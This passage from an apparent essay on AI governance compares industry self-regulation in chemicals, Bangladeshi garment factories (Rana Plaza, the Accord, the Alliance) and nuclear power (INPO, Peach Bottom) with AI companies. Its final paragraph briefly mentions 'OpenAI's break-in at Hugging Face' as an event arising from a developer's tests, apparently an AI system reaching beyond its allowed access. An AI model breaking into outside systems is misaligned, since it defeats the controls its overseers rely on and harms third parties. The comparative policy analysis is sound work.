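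The same two economists also found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. Voluntary rules seem to work where companies already bear much of the damage, which would explain both results. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while its neighbours breathe most of the pollution. By analogy, AI companies should be fairly good at preventing the theft of their models and much worse at preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

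For years before 2013, clothing brands relied on voluntary audits of their suppliers. A study of over 800 Nike suppliers by Richard Locke and colleagues (2007) found that conditions at nearly 80% of them stayed the same or got worse under the company's monitoring. In 2012, a factory in Karachi received a respected safety certificate a few weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories in the building without reporting that it was unsafe.

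The Bangladesh Accord, which brands and unions signed within weeks of the collapse, was a contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the buildings and published the results. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, but also had to make sure factories could afford them. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the award in the brand's home courts. They took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and both settled, one for $2.3 million.

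The contract may not deserve credit for everything that followed, because a rival programme also reported progress without giving unions comparable power to enforce it. American retailers such as Walmart and Gap avoided the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by 2018. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Alliance had fewer factories and each programme counted its own progress. Still, they suggest that the threat to stop buying mattered at least as much as arbitration. The contract's main contribution may have been to hold the brands' attention after the news coverage faded.

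Laura Boudreau (2024) provides better evidence on one part of the Alliance's work. In an experiment with 84 Bangladeshi factories, the retailers enforced a local legal requirement for safety committees at a randomly chosen group of factories first. Compliance rose in that group, and safety improved slightly. The retailers were enforcing a standard that was already law but that the government had not enforced.

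The American nuclear industry founded its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every company that runs a reactor belongs to it. Its teams, which include experts from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it, and the chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply after the institute was founded, but there is no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same years.

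*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at one plant could close them all. That belief gave each company a reason to care about the others' conduct, but it was not always enough to make a company change. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left.

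AI companies resemble reactor operators in one way, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face made every developer's tests a public concern. But most reactor operators were local monopolies with regulated prices and lost nothing by helping each other, while AI companies compete for the same customers and risk antitrust suits when they cooperate. AI companies also have no equivalent of the regulator that closed Peach Bottom. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence in October was about as blunt as the institute's warnings, but no American agency has standing power to keep a model switched off until the company produces better evidence.
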